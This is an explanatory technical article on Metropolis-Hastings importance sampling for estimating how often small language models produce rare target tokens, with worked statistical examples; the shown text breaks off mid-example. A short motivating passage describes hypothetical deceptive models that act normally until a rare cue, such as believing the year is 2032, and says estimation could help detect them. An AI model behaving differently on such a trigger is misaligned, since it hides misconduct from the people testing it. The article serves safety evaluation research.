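# Metropolis-Hastings sampling over inputs for estimating the probability of rare language model behaviours

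## The probability to be estimated, and why plain sampling misses it

Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) estimates how often a language model produces an output so rare that ordinary testing would probably never show it. It runs a random walk through possible inputs, steers the walk towards inputs that favour the rare output, and then corrects the estimate for this steering. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton developed the method at the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

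Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general task low-probability estimation. It starts from a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x), an input distribution p, which assigns a probability to every possible input, and a yes-or-no property C, which equals 1 when an output has the property. The quantity to estimate is

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from p.

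Both p and C need a formal specification, so that a computer can evaluate them without human judgement. C can still capture behaviours described informally, such as "M writes buggy code". For this example, Wu and Hilton suggest passing M's output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and setting C to 1 if the reply ends in yes. In the scenario in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, C is a "catastrophe detector" that flags any proposal from an AI engineering assistant that would cause large-scale harm. According to the same post, nobody yet knows how to build a good enough detector.

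### Tokens, logits and the target event

The experiments behind MHIS use a much humbler property. A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters (often a word or part of one) from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, the logit, for every token that might come next. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, his undergraduate thesis, explains the usual next step: the model gives each token a probability proportional to exp(logit / temperature) and draws one at random. At temperature 0 all the probability falls on the token with the highest logit, so the same input always yields the same output. (The temperature T in MHIS is a separate parameter.)

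Wu and Hilton decode at temperature 0, fix one target token t, and ask how often t comes out on top. Writing Mᵢ(x) for the logit of token i on input x, they want

Pr[Mₜ(x) > Mᵢ(x) for every i ≠ t], with x drawn from p.

The target event is that t has the highest logit, and Mₜ(x) is the target logit. In a recorded talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) used "tree" as his example of a target token. The word is harmless, and Wu and Hilton concede that a simple filter would stop any single harmful token. The token is a proxy for more harmful behaviour, with the advantage that its true frequency can be measured.

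The input determines the model's output, so the only randomness is in the draw of x. "The probability that the model misbehaves" can also mean the probability of a bad response to one fixed prompt, estimated by sampling many responses at a temperature above 0 and counting the bad ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses that problem. At temperature 0, this second probability is always 0 or 1, because a fixed prompt either produces the target token or does not. Hilton remarked that the distinction is partly a matter of convention, because one can count the random bits used in sampling as part of the input. The MHIS experiments use no such bits, so their inputs are just prompts.

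### The eight input distributions

Wu and Hilton ran their methods on eight distributions over short prompts.

| Name | Tokens | What the prompts contain |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised tokens, weighted by frequency in Python code |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, always ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, always starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation |
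| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
| spanish | 25 | Tokens of letters and spaces, weighted by frequency in Spanish text |
| icl | 29 | A repeated pattern of the form "A for …", "R for …" |

A hex prompt resembles a computer checksum, and one example begins "aa5acbf6aad4". An icl (in-context learning) prompt sets up a pattern for the model to continue. One starts "A for American R for Return C for crack" and ends "Y for your V for". The single letters before the last one always spell ARCTHEORY, each is paired with a random word that starts with it, and the last letter is uniformly random.

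Every distribution draws the token at each position independently, so p(x) is a product of one factor per position, p₁(x₁) × … × pₖ(xₖ). This makes p easy to sample and makes the exact probability of any prompt computable, which importance sampling needs. It also means the prompts don't read like real text. A prompt from the english distribution is a string of common words in no sensible order, and Hilton said in his talk that such distributions cannot be very rich. To avoid overfitting their methods to the test distributions, Wu and Hilton developed them on the first four distributions in the table and used the last four only after the methods were final.

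### What naive sampling returns

Naive sampling draws n inputs from p, runs the model on each, and estimates the probability as the fraction that produce the target event. This estimate is correct on average. If the true probability is μ, the expected number of hits is nμ, and the method works well when nμ is large.

Wu and Hilton allowed each method about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model calls and picked target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For a token with probability 10⁻⁶, 65,536 draws give 0.07 expected hits. About 94 runs in 100 get no hits and produce an estimate of 0. The other six get at least one hit and produce an estimate of at least 1/65,536, about 15 times the true value, so no run comes close to the truth. For a token at 10⁻⁹, only about one run in 15,000 gets a hit. Wu and Hilton say that naive sampling would almost never give a positive estimate with this budget.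 That is fair for most of the range, but at 10⁻⁵ nearly half of all runs would get a hit.

An output of 0 from 65,536 draws still rules out, at 95% confidence, any probability above roughly 5 × 10⁻⁵. But it cannot be used to distinguish between probabilities far below that bound, such as 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰.

The estimate improves slowly with more draws. The typical relative error of the count is about 1/√(nμ), so an accuracy of 10% takes around 100 hits and therefore 100/μ draws, or a hundred billion when μ is 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² draws (about 4.3 billion) for each combination of model and distribution to get ground-truth probabilities for their comparison, which was feasible because their models had at most four layers. Even then, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times on average, so the ground truth at the bottom of the range is uncertain by about half its value.

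### Why such small numbers matter

One reason to estimate such small probabilities is that language models are used so heavily. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query these models billions of times a day. If a behaviour occurs on one query in a billion, three billion independent queries have about a 95% chance of containing at least one instance. Parulekar and Liu (2026) also note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that large-scale use can eventually make low-probability events certain. If a behaviour must never happen, finding no instances in a hundred thousand test prompts gives little assurance.

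Rare inputs may also become more common after release, when prompts differ from those in training and some users deliberately look for ones that break the model. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad outputs and train the model on them. Wu and Hilton note that protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to another, and ARC adds in its post that users may search with more resources than the developers had.

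ARC is most interested in models that behave badly only on a rare cue. Hilton's example is a model that acts normally until its input convinces it that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that other details, such as the name of the president, do not fit. Hilton suggests randomising those details, so that the tester can write down a distribution that includes the convincing combination without having to find it. That combination may have a tiny probability, so a good estimator of tiny probabilities would be useful. Wu and Hilton add that catastrophe must be defined so strictly that a harmless model could not meet the definition by accident. ARC expects the probability of catastrophe to be so much higher for deceptive models than for harmless ones that even a rough estimate would separate them. This argument is still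 theoretical, as the experiments on small transformers involve no deceptive model.

A member of Hilton's audience asked why a probability under one chosen distribution should be informative about the inputs that actually arrive, if the worry is that inputs will change. Hilton answered that adversarial training has the same difficulty, because it also requires someone to think of plausible situations in advance, but he was unsure how good an answer that was.

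The objection is correct about what the number means. A probability under p depends on both the model and p, so the same token can be common under one distribution and extremely rare under another. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also build an artificial prompt distribution in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, and they tell readers to treat their probabilities as "controlled reference measures", not as rates in deployment. A developer who wants a deployment rate can instead use the method OpenAI describes in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which takes de-identified conversations from an earlier release, has the new model write the next response, and counts the failures. This is still direct counting, though on realistic inputs, and as Eshra and colleagues observe, it loses resolution once failures become rare enough. *Forecasting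 Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that using optimisation to search for bad inputs has the opposite problem, because it can find behaviours too rare ever to occur in practice.

How much the objection matters depends on why we want the estimate. The argument from volume holds only if p resembles real use, and none of the eight test distributions does. The argument from rare cues requires only that p give the cue some probability, so an artificial p is acceptable if it is broad enough to include the cue. Comparing two models under the same p is also legitimate without any claim about deployment.

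### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling is the standard statistical remedy for an event that p almost never produces. One draws inputs from another distribution q, under which the event is more common, and multiplies each hit by the ratio p(x)/q(x), its importance weight. Writing 1[event] for a quantity that is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the method rests on one identity:

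Pr[event] = E over p of 1[event] = E over q of (p(x)/q(x)) × 1[event].

The two averages are equal because q(x) cancels when we write the second as a sum over inputs. This only requires q to give nonzero probability to every input that can occur under p and triggers the event.

Suppose p makes a million inputs equally likely and ten of them trigger the event, so the true probability is 10⁻⁵. Ten thousand draws from p would give 0.1 hits on average. Suppose also that all ten triggers lie in a recognisable family of 1,000 inputs, and let q pick from that family half the time and from everything else the other half. Each member of the family then has probability 1/2,000 under q instead of 1/1,000,000, so its weight is 0.002. Ten thousand draws from q give 50 hits on average. With 50 hits, the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁵, which equals the true probability, and the typical error is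 about 14%.

The method goes wrong if the example has an eleventh trigger outside the family. Its weight is about 2, a thousand times that of the others, and q produces it in only about one run in 200. Nearly every run misses it and gives a slightly low estimate, while the few that include it give about 19 times the true value. Hilton said in his talk that q should favour the triggering inputs but cover them representatively, because concentrating on a small subset creates huge weights elsewhere.

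### Why MHIS needs a Markov chain

MHIS uses a tilted distribution for q, which multiplies p(x) by a factor that grows with the target logit. This distribution is hard to sample from. Turning these products into probabilities requires dividing them by their sum over all inputs, the normalising constant. With just 100 possible tokens at each of 33 positions, there are 10⁶⁶ inputs, far too many to add up. A program also cannot draw the tokens one position at a time, as it can under p, because a token's effect on the target logit depends on the tokens around it. But it can compare the probabilities of two inputs with little compute, by running the model on both and taking the ratio of their products, because the unknown constant cancels.

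A Markov chain, a random sequence of states in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one, can generate samples using such ratios. A distribution is stationary for the chain if, whenever the present state follows it, the next state does too. If the number of states is finite, as it is for prompts of fixed length, and the chain can get from any state to any other and does not fall into a fixed cycle, then the distribution of its state approaches the stationary distribution from any starting point.

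If input B should appear three times as often as input A, the chain can always move from A to B, and from B move to A with probability 1/3 and otherwise stay. When many copies of the chain are running, with a quarter at A and three quarters at B, a quarter of all copies move from A to B at the next step. A third of those at B, also a quarter of all copies, move to A, so the proportions stay the same. This rule uses only the 3-to-1 ratio, not the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. The starting point matters at first. For a chain that starts at A, the probability of being at A is 1, 0, 1/3, 2/9, 7/27 and so on, approaching 1/4.

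In MHIS the states are whole prompts, and the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm supplies a rule for moving between them whose stationary distribution is q.

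## The reweighted input distribution and the estimate built from it

### The tilted distribution

Wu and Hilton define the tilted distribution with an exponential factor:

q(x) = p(x) × exp(Mₜ(x)/T) / Z.

Here Z is the normalising constant, the average of exp(Mₜ/T) under p, and the temperature T controls how strongly q favours prompts with a high target logit. If p makes two prompts equally likely and one has a target logit 2 higher than the other, q makes that prompt 2.7 times as likely as the other when T = 2, 7.4 times when T = 1 and 55 times when T = 0.5. For very large T, q is almost the same as p. As T approaches 0, q concentrates on the prompts with the highest target logit. Because exp(Mₜ/T) is never 0, q gives positive probability to every prompt that p does, as importance sampling requires.

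The exponential form may look arbitrary, but it has an exact justification. A common measure of how far a distribution r departs from p is the KL divergence, KL(r‖p), which is the average under r of ln(r(x)/p(x)). It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Wu and Hilton note that, of all distributions r, the tilted distribution maximises

E over r of Mₜ(x) − T × KL(r‖p).

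Substituting the definition of q shows why, because this expression then becomes T ln Z − T × KL(r‖q). Only the last term depends on r, and it is zero exactly when r = q. So no other distribution with the same divergence from p as q has a higher average target logit. Staying close to p matters because the importance weights p/q become more uneven as q moves away from p.

If Z could be computed, the best q would be p restricted to the prompts that trigger the event. Every weight would then equal the true probability μ, so a single sample would give the exact answer. But computing those weights requires already knowing μ. A walk that started outside the event would also get no guidance toward it, because q gives every prompt there probability 0. The target logit can rise gradually as a prompt gets closer to triggering the event, and Wu and Hilton call it the most natural score that depends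 on the entire input. It is an imperfect guide because their models choose among 48,262 tokens, and a change to the prompt can raise the target logit while raising a competing token's logit even more.

### ITGIS tilts each position separately

Wu and Hilton's other importance-sampling method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), does without a Markov chain. It keeps the token positions independent, as they are under p, and tilts each one separately:

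qᵢ(xᵢ) is proportional to pᵢ(xᵢ) × exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

Here sᵢ(xᵢ) is a score for placing token xᵢ at position i, and ITGIS estimates it from gradients. ITGIS represents a prompt as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary token, and treats the entries as continuous numbers. The gradient of the target logit with respect to an entry approximates how much the logit would change if that token were at that position, up to a constant shared by all tokens there. The score is the average of this gradient over prompts drawn from q.

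This definition is circular because q depends on the scores and the scores depend on q. The program therefore starts with all scores at 0, which makes q equal to p, and draws a first batch of 256 prompts. The batch's average gradient gives new scores, which give a new q for the next batch, and this repeats for 256 batches. Each update also includes the earlier gradients, whose influence is multiplied by 0.9 with each batch. The program computes an importance-sampling estimate from each batch, using the q that produced it, and returns the average of the 256 estimates. Since each q is a product of known factors, the program can calculate every weight exactly, and the estimate is correct on average.

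ITGIS misses interactions between tokens because it accounts only for what each token contributes by itself. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt match. Suppose 100 tokens are equally likely at each of these positions, and a match raises the logit by 5. No token raises the logit more than any other on average, so all the scores are equal and 1% of ITGIS samples have a match, the same as under p. The tilted distribution of MHIS with T = 1 multiplies the probability of every matching prompt by e⁵, or about 148, before renormalising, so 60% of its samples have a match.

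Better scores would not solve the problem, because when positions are independent, matches can only become common if both positions concentrate on the same token. The other 99 matching pairs would then turn up rarely and with huge weights, as in the earlier example of the eleventh trigger.

### From samples to a probability

For the tilted distribution, the importance weight of a prompt is

p(x)/q(x) = Z × exp(−Mₜ(x)/T).

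The weight depends on the prompt only through the target logit, and prompts with a high target logit count for less because q produces them too often. Z is unknown, so Wu and Hilton estimate it by reusing the samples from q, which avoids the extra model calls needed for a separate set of prompts drawn from p. The average of exp(−Mₜ/T) under q is the sum of q(x) × exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over all prompts. This exponential cancels the one in q(x), leaving the sum of p(x)/Z, which is 1/Z.

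Write wⱼ = exp(−Mₜ(xⱼ)/T) for the j-th of n samples. The estimate of Z is then n divided by the sum of all the wⱼ. Inserting this into the importance-sampling average, the n cancels and leaves a simple ratio:

estimate = (sum of wⱼ over samples that show the event) / (sum of wⱼ over all samples).

Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling. The estimate is always between 0 and 1, and adding the same constant to every target logit does not change it. If no retained sample shows the event, the numerator is 0 and so is the estimate.

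For example, suppose one prompt in 1,000 triggers the event, every trigger has a target logit of 7, and every other prompt has a target logit of 0. With T = 1, the tilt multiplies each trigger's probability by e⁷, about 1,097, before normalisation, so triggers make up 52% of q. A typical set of 1,000 samples contains 523 triggers, each with weight 1/1,097, and 477 ordinary prompts, each with weight 1. The triggers' weights sum to 0.477 and all the weights sum to about 477.5. The estimate is the ratio of these sums, about 0.001, which matches the true probability.

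The ratio is consistent, meaning it approaches the true probability as the number of samples n grows, because its numerator and denominator, each divided by n, approach the right averages. But it is biased at any finite n, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. With a single sample, the weight cancels, and the estimate is 1 if the sample shows the event and 0 if it does not. The average of this estimate is the probability of the event under q, which is 0.52 in the example, while the true probability is 0.001. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Wu and Hilton's description of importance sampling as unbiased refers to the general method, with exact weights and exact samples from q. MHIS has neither, since it estimates Z and its walk follows q only approximately.

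The last line of the MHIS pseudocode in Wu's thesis multiplies each hit by exp(Mₜ/T)/Z, which is q/p, the inverse of the correct weight. In the example above, this would give an estimate of about 270 for a probability of 0.001. The error is probably a slip in the write-up, because the text just before the pseudocode uses p/q, as does the first version of Wu and Hilton's paper (October 2024), which has no pseudocode for MHIS. Checking whether the experiments also used the wrong weight would require their code.

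### How strong the tilt should be

A stronger tilt produces more hits, which makes the numerator of the ratio more precise. But the denominator represents all of p, which is mostly ordinary prompts with low target logits. If the tilt is so strong that q hardly ever produces these prompts, the denominator becomes unreliable. The restricted distribution that would be ideal if Z were known is useless here, because every sample would show the event and the ratio would always be 1.

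A Gaussian example makes the trade-off precise. Suppose the target logit has a normal distribution under p, and the event occurs whenever the logit is at least z = 4.75 standard deviations above its mean. The probability of the event is then 10⁻⁶. (In a real model the threshold is the highest competing logit, which varies from prompt to prompt.) Multiplying a normal density by exp(logit/T) gives another normal density with the same width and a higher mean. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is

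s = (standard deviation of the logit) / T.

For a logit with a standard deviation of 3, a temperature of 1.26 gives s = 2.375, which moves the centre of the distribution halfway to the event. A temperature of 0.63 gives s = 4.75 and moves it all the way. The fraction of samples from q that show the event is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z − s.

The effective sample size of the denominator is (sum of wⱼ)² / (sum of wⱼ²). It equals n if all weights are equal and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. In the Gaussian case, the average of w is proportional to exp(s²/2) and the average of w² is proportional to exp(2s²). Dividing the square of the first average by the second gives an effective sample size of about n × exp(−s²). Because the shift s is squared in the exponent, the effective sample size falls slowly at first and then very steeply as s grows.

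The table assumes 65,536 independent samples from q. The error is the standard deviation of the estimate as a percentage of the true value, calculated with the usual large-sample approximation. The last two rows give no error figure because the approximation fails when the effective sample size is below 1.

| Shift s | Samples showing the event | Effective sample size of the denominator | Error |
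|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tilt) | 0.07 | 65,536 | about 390% |
| 1.59 | 52 | 5,300 | 15% |
| 2.375 (half way) | 575 | 230 | 8% |
| 3.55 | 7,600 | 0.2 | – |
| 4.75 (all the way) | 32,800 | 0.00001 | – |

At a shift of s = 2.375, half way to the event, only about 0.9% of the samples are hits, but that still gives 575 hits, and the denominator is as precise as it would be with 230 independent samples. The error is smallest at a shift of about 2.2, where it is around 7%. Naive sampling would need about 180 million draws to match that error. The bias of the ratio is negligible in this range, at about 0.4% for s = 2.375.

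If Z were known exactly, the tilt could go to s = 4.75, and the error would be 1%. The tilt stops half way mainly because the same samples have to cover both the event and the rest of p. For such a ratio, the ideal q would draw half its samples from the prompts that trigger the event and half from the rest of p, which would also bring the error below 1%. A single tilt cannot do this in the Gaussian case, because it produces only one peak, which has to lie somewhere between the two regions. This is one reason to combine samples from several tilts.

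The effective sample sizes in the last two rows make strong tilts look worse than they usually are, because they describe an average over all possible runs, in which a few extremely bad runs count heavily. The lowest of 65,536 samples from a normal distribution typically lies about 4.2 standard deviations below the mean. With s = 4.75, the lowest sample is therefore typically about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean of p, and the samples miss more than two thirds of p's probability mass. The denominator is too small by a similar proportion, and by a rough calculation the typical estimate is two to four times the true value. With s = 3.55, the typical estimate is only about 20% too high. These errors are too large for a precise estimate, but small enough to tell whether a probability is closer to 10⁻⁶ or to 10⁻⁹.

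### The harmonic-mean problem

MHIS estimates Z by averaging exp(−Mₜ/T) over samples from q and taking the reciprocal. The estimate is therefore the harmonic mean of exp(Mₜ/T) over those samples. Statisticians have long used estimates of this form, mostly with poor results.

The estimate comes from Bayesian statistics, where one multiplies a prior distribution over a model's parameters by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data given each parameter value, and normalises the product to get the posterior distribution. The normalising constant is the marginal likelihood, the average likelihood under the prior, which statisticians use to compare models. In MHIS, p corresponds to the prior, exp(Mₜ/T) to the likelihood, q to the posterior and Z to the marginal likelihood. In 1994, Newton and Raftery proposed estimating the marginal likelihood by the harmonic mean of the likelihoods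 at points sampled from the posterior. This was attractive because a Markov chain had usually produced those samples already.

According to *Harmonic mean estimator*, a documentation page for statistical software, Radford Neal immediately recognised that this estimator can fail catastrophically, and in 2008 he called it the worst Monte Carlo method ever. Wolpert (2002), in *Stable Limit Laws for Marginal Probabilities from MCMC Streams*, accepts that the harmonic mean converges to the right value but tries to make it converge faster. The estimator can fail because the posterior is usually much narrower than the prior, so samples from a narrow distribution are used to estimate a property of a broad one. Most of the sum comes from a few points in the tails of the posterior, where the likelihood is tiny and its reciprocal enormous, and a run of ordinary length may contain none of them.

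The earlier example with triggers at logit 7 shows how this can affect MHIS. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the triggers' multiplier to e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, and ordinary prompts fall to 0.08% of q. A set of 1,000 independent samples then has a 44% chance of containing no ordinary prompts. If it contains none, the numerator and denominator are equal and the estimate is 1, a thousand times too high. The sample weights give no sign of the failure, because they are all equal and the effective sample size is therefore 1,000, the highest possible value. A low effective sample size is still a reliable warning, but samples that miss most of p can also produce a high one.

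Wu and Hilton say that their way of estimating Z matters little in practice, because most of the error comes from other steps. This is compatible with Neal's warning, partly because they chose T by testing which values gave accurate estimates, which would tend to reject any tilt strong enough to ruin the denominator. Their setting is also milder than the worst Bayesian cases, where the variance of the weights can be infinite. Here it is always finite, because there are finitely many prompts of a given length and their logits are bounded. In the Gaussian example, even a tilt twice as strong as it should be typically puts the estimate off by a factor of two to four, which is modest for a method that has to distinguish between probabilities across four orders of magnitude.

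In the Gaussian example at the half-way tilt, the denominator contributes about two thirds of the variance of the estimate, which also suggests that errors from other steps must be large to dominate. That share is harmless with independent samples, where the total error is 8%. A walk that is slow to find the important prompts can cause errors many times larger, and the choice of estimator for Z then hardly matters. With a much better walk, the estimate of Z could become the limiting factor.

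Drawing separate prompts from p to estimate Z would not help much in the Gaussian case. The average of exp(Mₜ/T) under p depends on rare prompts with high logits, the average of exp(−Mₜ/T) under q depends on rare prompts with low ones, and both have an effective sample size of n × exp(−s²). Statisticians have found that it works better to choose a normalised distribution φ that is narrower than q and average φ(x)/(p(x) × exp(Mₜ(x)/T)) over the samples from q. This average also estimates 1/Z, but the ratio stays moderate because φ is small where q is small. For MHIS, φ would have to be a distribution over prompts whose probabilities can be computed exactly, and a product distribution like the one ITGIS learns would be a natural candidate.

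### Choosing T

The half-way rule cannot be applied directly because it requires knowing how far out the event lies, which is equivalent to knowing its probability. Wu and Hilton instead chose T by trial and error. Wu reports that they tried nine values from 0.2 to 5, each about 1.5 times the one before. They ran the method with each value on 100 random target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and kept the value that gave the most accurate estimates. They used more common tokens than those in the main test to avoid fitting T to the test itself. They repeated the search for each of the eight input distributions, three models, and two importance-sampling methods.

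For MHIS, the chosen temperatures ranged from 0.67 to 3.34. The best value was 0.67 for hexadecimal prompts and 2.24 for camel and Spanish prompts on every model. For prompts of the "He screamed:" type, the best value fell from 3.34 on the one-layer model to 1.00 on the four-layer model. For ITGIS, the range was wider, from 0.30 to 5.00. A temperature of 5.00, the weakest tilt tested, was best for hexadecimal prompts on the four-layer model, which suggests that the separate tilts were of little use there.

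Under the half-way rule, tuning on more common tokens makes the tilt too weak for the rare ones. A token with probability 10⁻⁴ lies about 3.7 standard deviations out, and a token with probability 10⁻⁷ about 5.2. If their logits vary equally, the rarer token needs a temperature about 1.4 times lower, which is nearly a full step on the grid of nine values. Wu acknowledges that more effort, such as tuning on more and rarer tokens, would probably improve the results moderately. The Gaussian example is consistent with a moderate improvement, since a shift of 1.59, one step weaker than half way, only increases the error from 8% to 15%. It also suggests that a weak tilt is the safer mistake, since a shift one step stronger than half way leaves an effective sample size of 0.2.

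No single temperature suits every token, because the logits of different tokens vary by different amounts and their events lie at different distances from the mean. Wu and Hilton nevertheless used the same T for all the target tokens of a given distribution and model. For a token with probability 10⁻⁹, the bottom of their range, z is about 6, and the Gaussian error would be about 25% even with the best T for that token and 65,536 independent samples.

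The tuning also takes far more computation than a single estimate. If each trial used the full 65,536 samples, nine temperatures and 100 tokens would require about 59 million model calls for one distribution and one model. Wu and Hilton could run this many calls because their transformers were small, and they already had accurate probabilities for tens of thousands of possible tokens. Someone who wants to estimate the probability of one particular catastrophic behaviour would first have to find a set of similar, more common behaviours to tune on.

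## How a changed input is proposed, then accepted or rejected

With T fixed, MHIS gets samples from the tilted distribution q by a random walk through prompts. Wu and Hilton start the walk at a prompt drawn from p and repeat the following step thousands of times, where x is the current prompt and k is its length.

1. Pick one of the k positions at random, all with equal probability. Call it i.
2. Compute the gradient of the target logit at position i. This gives a number gᵥ(x) for every token v in the vocabulary.
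3. Draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to pᵢ(v) × exp(gᵥ(x)/T). The proposal x′ is the prompt x with v at position i.
4. Run the model on x′ to get its target logit and its gradient at position i.
5. Compute the acceptance ratio r, defined below.
6. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Move to x′ if the number is less than r, and otherwise stay at x. After the burn-in, record the prompt at which the walk now stands.

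The difference g_b(x) − g_a(x) estimates how much the target logit would change if token b replaced the current token a. Unlike ITGIS, MHIS recomputes the gradient at each prompt, so a token's score can depend on the other tokens around it. The factor pᵢ(v) restricts the walk to prompts that p allows, because a token with pᵢ(v) = 0 cannot be selected.

Write φ(x′|x) for the probability that a step from x proposes x′. The acceptance ratio is

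r = [q(x′) × φ(x|x′)] / [q(x) × φ(x′|x)].

The unknown constant Z cancels in q(x′)/q(x). The two φ terms correct for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. The earlier example with inputs A and B needed no such correction, because B was always the proposal from A, and A the proposal from B. Metropolis and colleagues published that simpler rule in 1953, and Hastings generalised it in 1970. In *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, the tutorial that Wu and Hilton cite, Robert (2015) notes that the rule works in theory with almost any proposal, but that in practice some proposals are so poor that the walk does not converge in a manageable time.

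### Why a rejection adds a repeat

When the walk stays where it is, the program records the old prompt again. The program keeps these repeats because they show how long the walk stays at each prompt. In the example with A and B, the walk always leaves A at once but spends three steps at B on average, so B appears three times as often. If we delete the repeats, the record reads A, B, A, B and so on, and each prompt makes up half of it.

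Douc and Robert (2009), in *A vanilla Rao-Blackwellization of Metropolis-Hastings algorithms*, state the general result. Let m(x) be the probability that a step leaves x. If the repeats are deleted, the remaining states follow a distribution proportional to q(x) × m(x) instead of q(x). Keeping the repeats cancels the extra factor m(x), because each visit to x is recorded 1/m(x) times in a row on average.

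In MHIS, deleting the repeats would probably make the estimates too low. Prompts that trigger the event tend to have high target logits, and most changes to such a prompt lower the logit, so the walk tends to leave them slowly. If each step were a third as likely to leave a triggering prompt as an ordinary one, the estimate without repeats would be about a third of the true probability.

### Why q is the stationary distribution

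The proof uses a condition called detailed balance. Write P(x→x′) for the probability that one step takes the walk from x to x′. Detailed balance holds if, for every pair of prompts,

q(x) × P(x→x′) = q(x′) × P(x′→x).

In a large collection of walks distributed according to q, this means that as many walks move from x to x′ as move back. To move from x to a different prompt x′, the walk must first propose x′ and then accept it, so P(x→x′) = φ(x′|x) × min(1, r). Multiplying by q(x) and inserting the definition of r gives

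q(x) × P(x→x′) = min[q(x) × φ(x′|x), q(x′) × φ(x|x′)].

Swapping x and x′ only swaps the two terms inside the minimum, so the right-hand side stays the same and detailed balance holds. Summing both sides of the detailed balance equation over all prompts x turns the left side into the probability of being at x′ after one step, if the walk followed q before it. The right side becomes q(x′) times the total probability of going anywhere from x′, which is 1, so the walk still follows q after the step. Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, prove the same two facts for general state spaces.

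This argument holds even if the gradient is inaccurate. An inaccurate gradient can slow the walk, but it cannot change the stationary distribution.

MHIS also meets the two other conditions for convergence, that the walk can reach every allowed prompt and does not fall into a fixed cycle. Tokens are independent under p, so replacing tokens one at a time can turn any allowed prompt into any other, and every prompt along the way is also allowed. Each replacement has a positive probability of being proposed and accepted. A fixed cycle is impossible because a step can always propose the token already there.

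The first condition can fail when tokens depend on each other. If p allowed only the prompts "yes yes" and "no no", a walk that changed one token at a time could never get from one to the other. Extending MHIS to realistic text would therefore require checking this condition, as well as finding a way to compute the proposal probabilities.

In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) examined three other gradient-based methods for sampling text, all of which treat text as points in a continuous space. They found that none samples correctly from its intended distribution over real text. For one method, MuCoLa, they computed the stationary distribution exactly on a toy model with two tokens, and it differed from the target at every step size. Such a method may still produce usable text, but it is unsuitable for MHIS because the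 importance weights p/q are only correct if the samples come from q.

### What the acceptance ratio corrects

The ratio becomes simpler when we insert the formulas for q and φ. Let a be the present token at position i and b the proposed one. The proposal probabilities contain a normaliser, the sum of the weights of all tokens at that position:

N(x) = sum over v of pᵢ(v) × exp(gᵥ(x)/T).

The two prompts differ at only one position, so q(x′)/q(x) equals pᵢ(b)/pᵢ(a) times exp([Mₜ(x′) − Mₜ(x)]/T). The forward proposal probability contains pᵢ(b), and the reverse one contains pᵢ(a). These factors cancel those from q, and the probability 1/k of picking position i cancels as well. What remains is

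r = exp([Mₜ(x′) − Mₜ(x) + g_a(x′) − g_b(x)]/T) × N(x)/N(x′).

The exponent contains the actual change in the target logit, plus the gradient score for the reverse move, minus the gradient score for the forward move. The token frequencies pᵢ now appear only in the normalisers.

Suppose that, with all the other tokens held fixed, the target logit is a linear function of the entries for position i in the table of zeros and ones. The gradient at that position is then the same at x and x′, and g_b − g_a equals the actual change in the logit. The exponent is 0 and the two normalisers are equal, so r = 1 and every proposal is accepted. Step 3 draws the new token from its exact conditional distribution under q, given the rest of the prompt. This is Gibbs sampling, which Roberts and Rosenthal describe as a special case of Metropolis-Hastings in which the acceptance probability is always 1.

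So rejections correct the gradient's error at one position, but the rejection rate does not measure how strongly positions interact. In the earlier example, the model's target logit is high only when the last two tokens match. If the logit is linear in each of these tokens when the other is fixed, the gradient at the last position correctly identifies the token that matches its neighbour. The walk then never rejects a proposal, even though the whole effect comes from an interaction. A model without any interactions could still cause many rejections if its logit were strongly nonlinear in each token.

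### An example with three tokens

Suppose a position allows only the tokens a, b and c, the current token is a, and T = 1. Using the gradient at the current prompt, we estimate that switching to b would raise the target logit by 4, but it actually raises it by only 1. Switching to c leaves the target logit unchanged, and the gradient estimate for c is correct.

| Token | Probability under p | Estimated logit change | Actual logit change | Proposal probability | Exact Gibbs probability |
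|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.791 |
| b | 0.08 | +4 | +1 | 0.826 | 0.191 |
| c | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.018 |

The weight of b in the proposal is 0.08 × e⁴ = 4.37, and the three weights add up to 5.29, so the step proposes b with probability 0.826. This is far too high, since exact Gibbs sampling would choose b with probability 0.191.

To compute the acceptance ratio, we also need the gradient at the new prompt. Suppose it is correct there and puts a and c at 1 below b. The reverse proposal from b to a then has probability 0.7912. Under q, the new prompt is 0.08 × e / 0.90 = 0.2416 times as likely as the old one. The ratio is therefore

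r = 0.2416 × 0.7912 / 0.8260 = 0.231.

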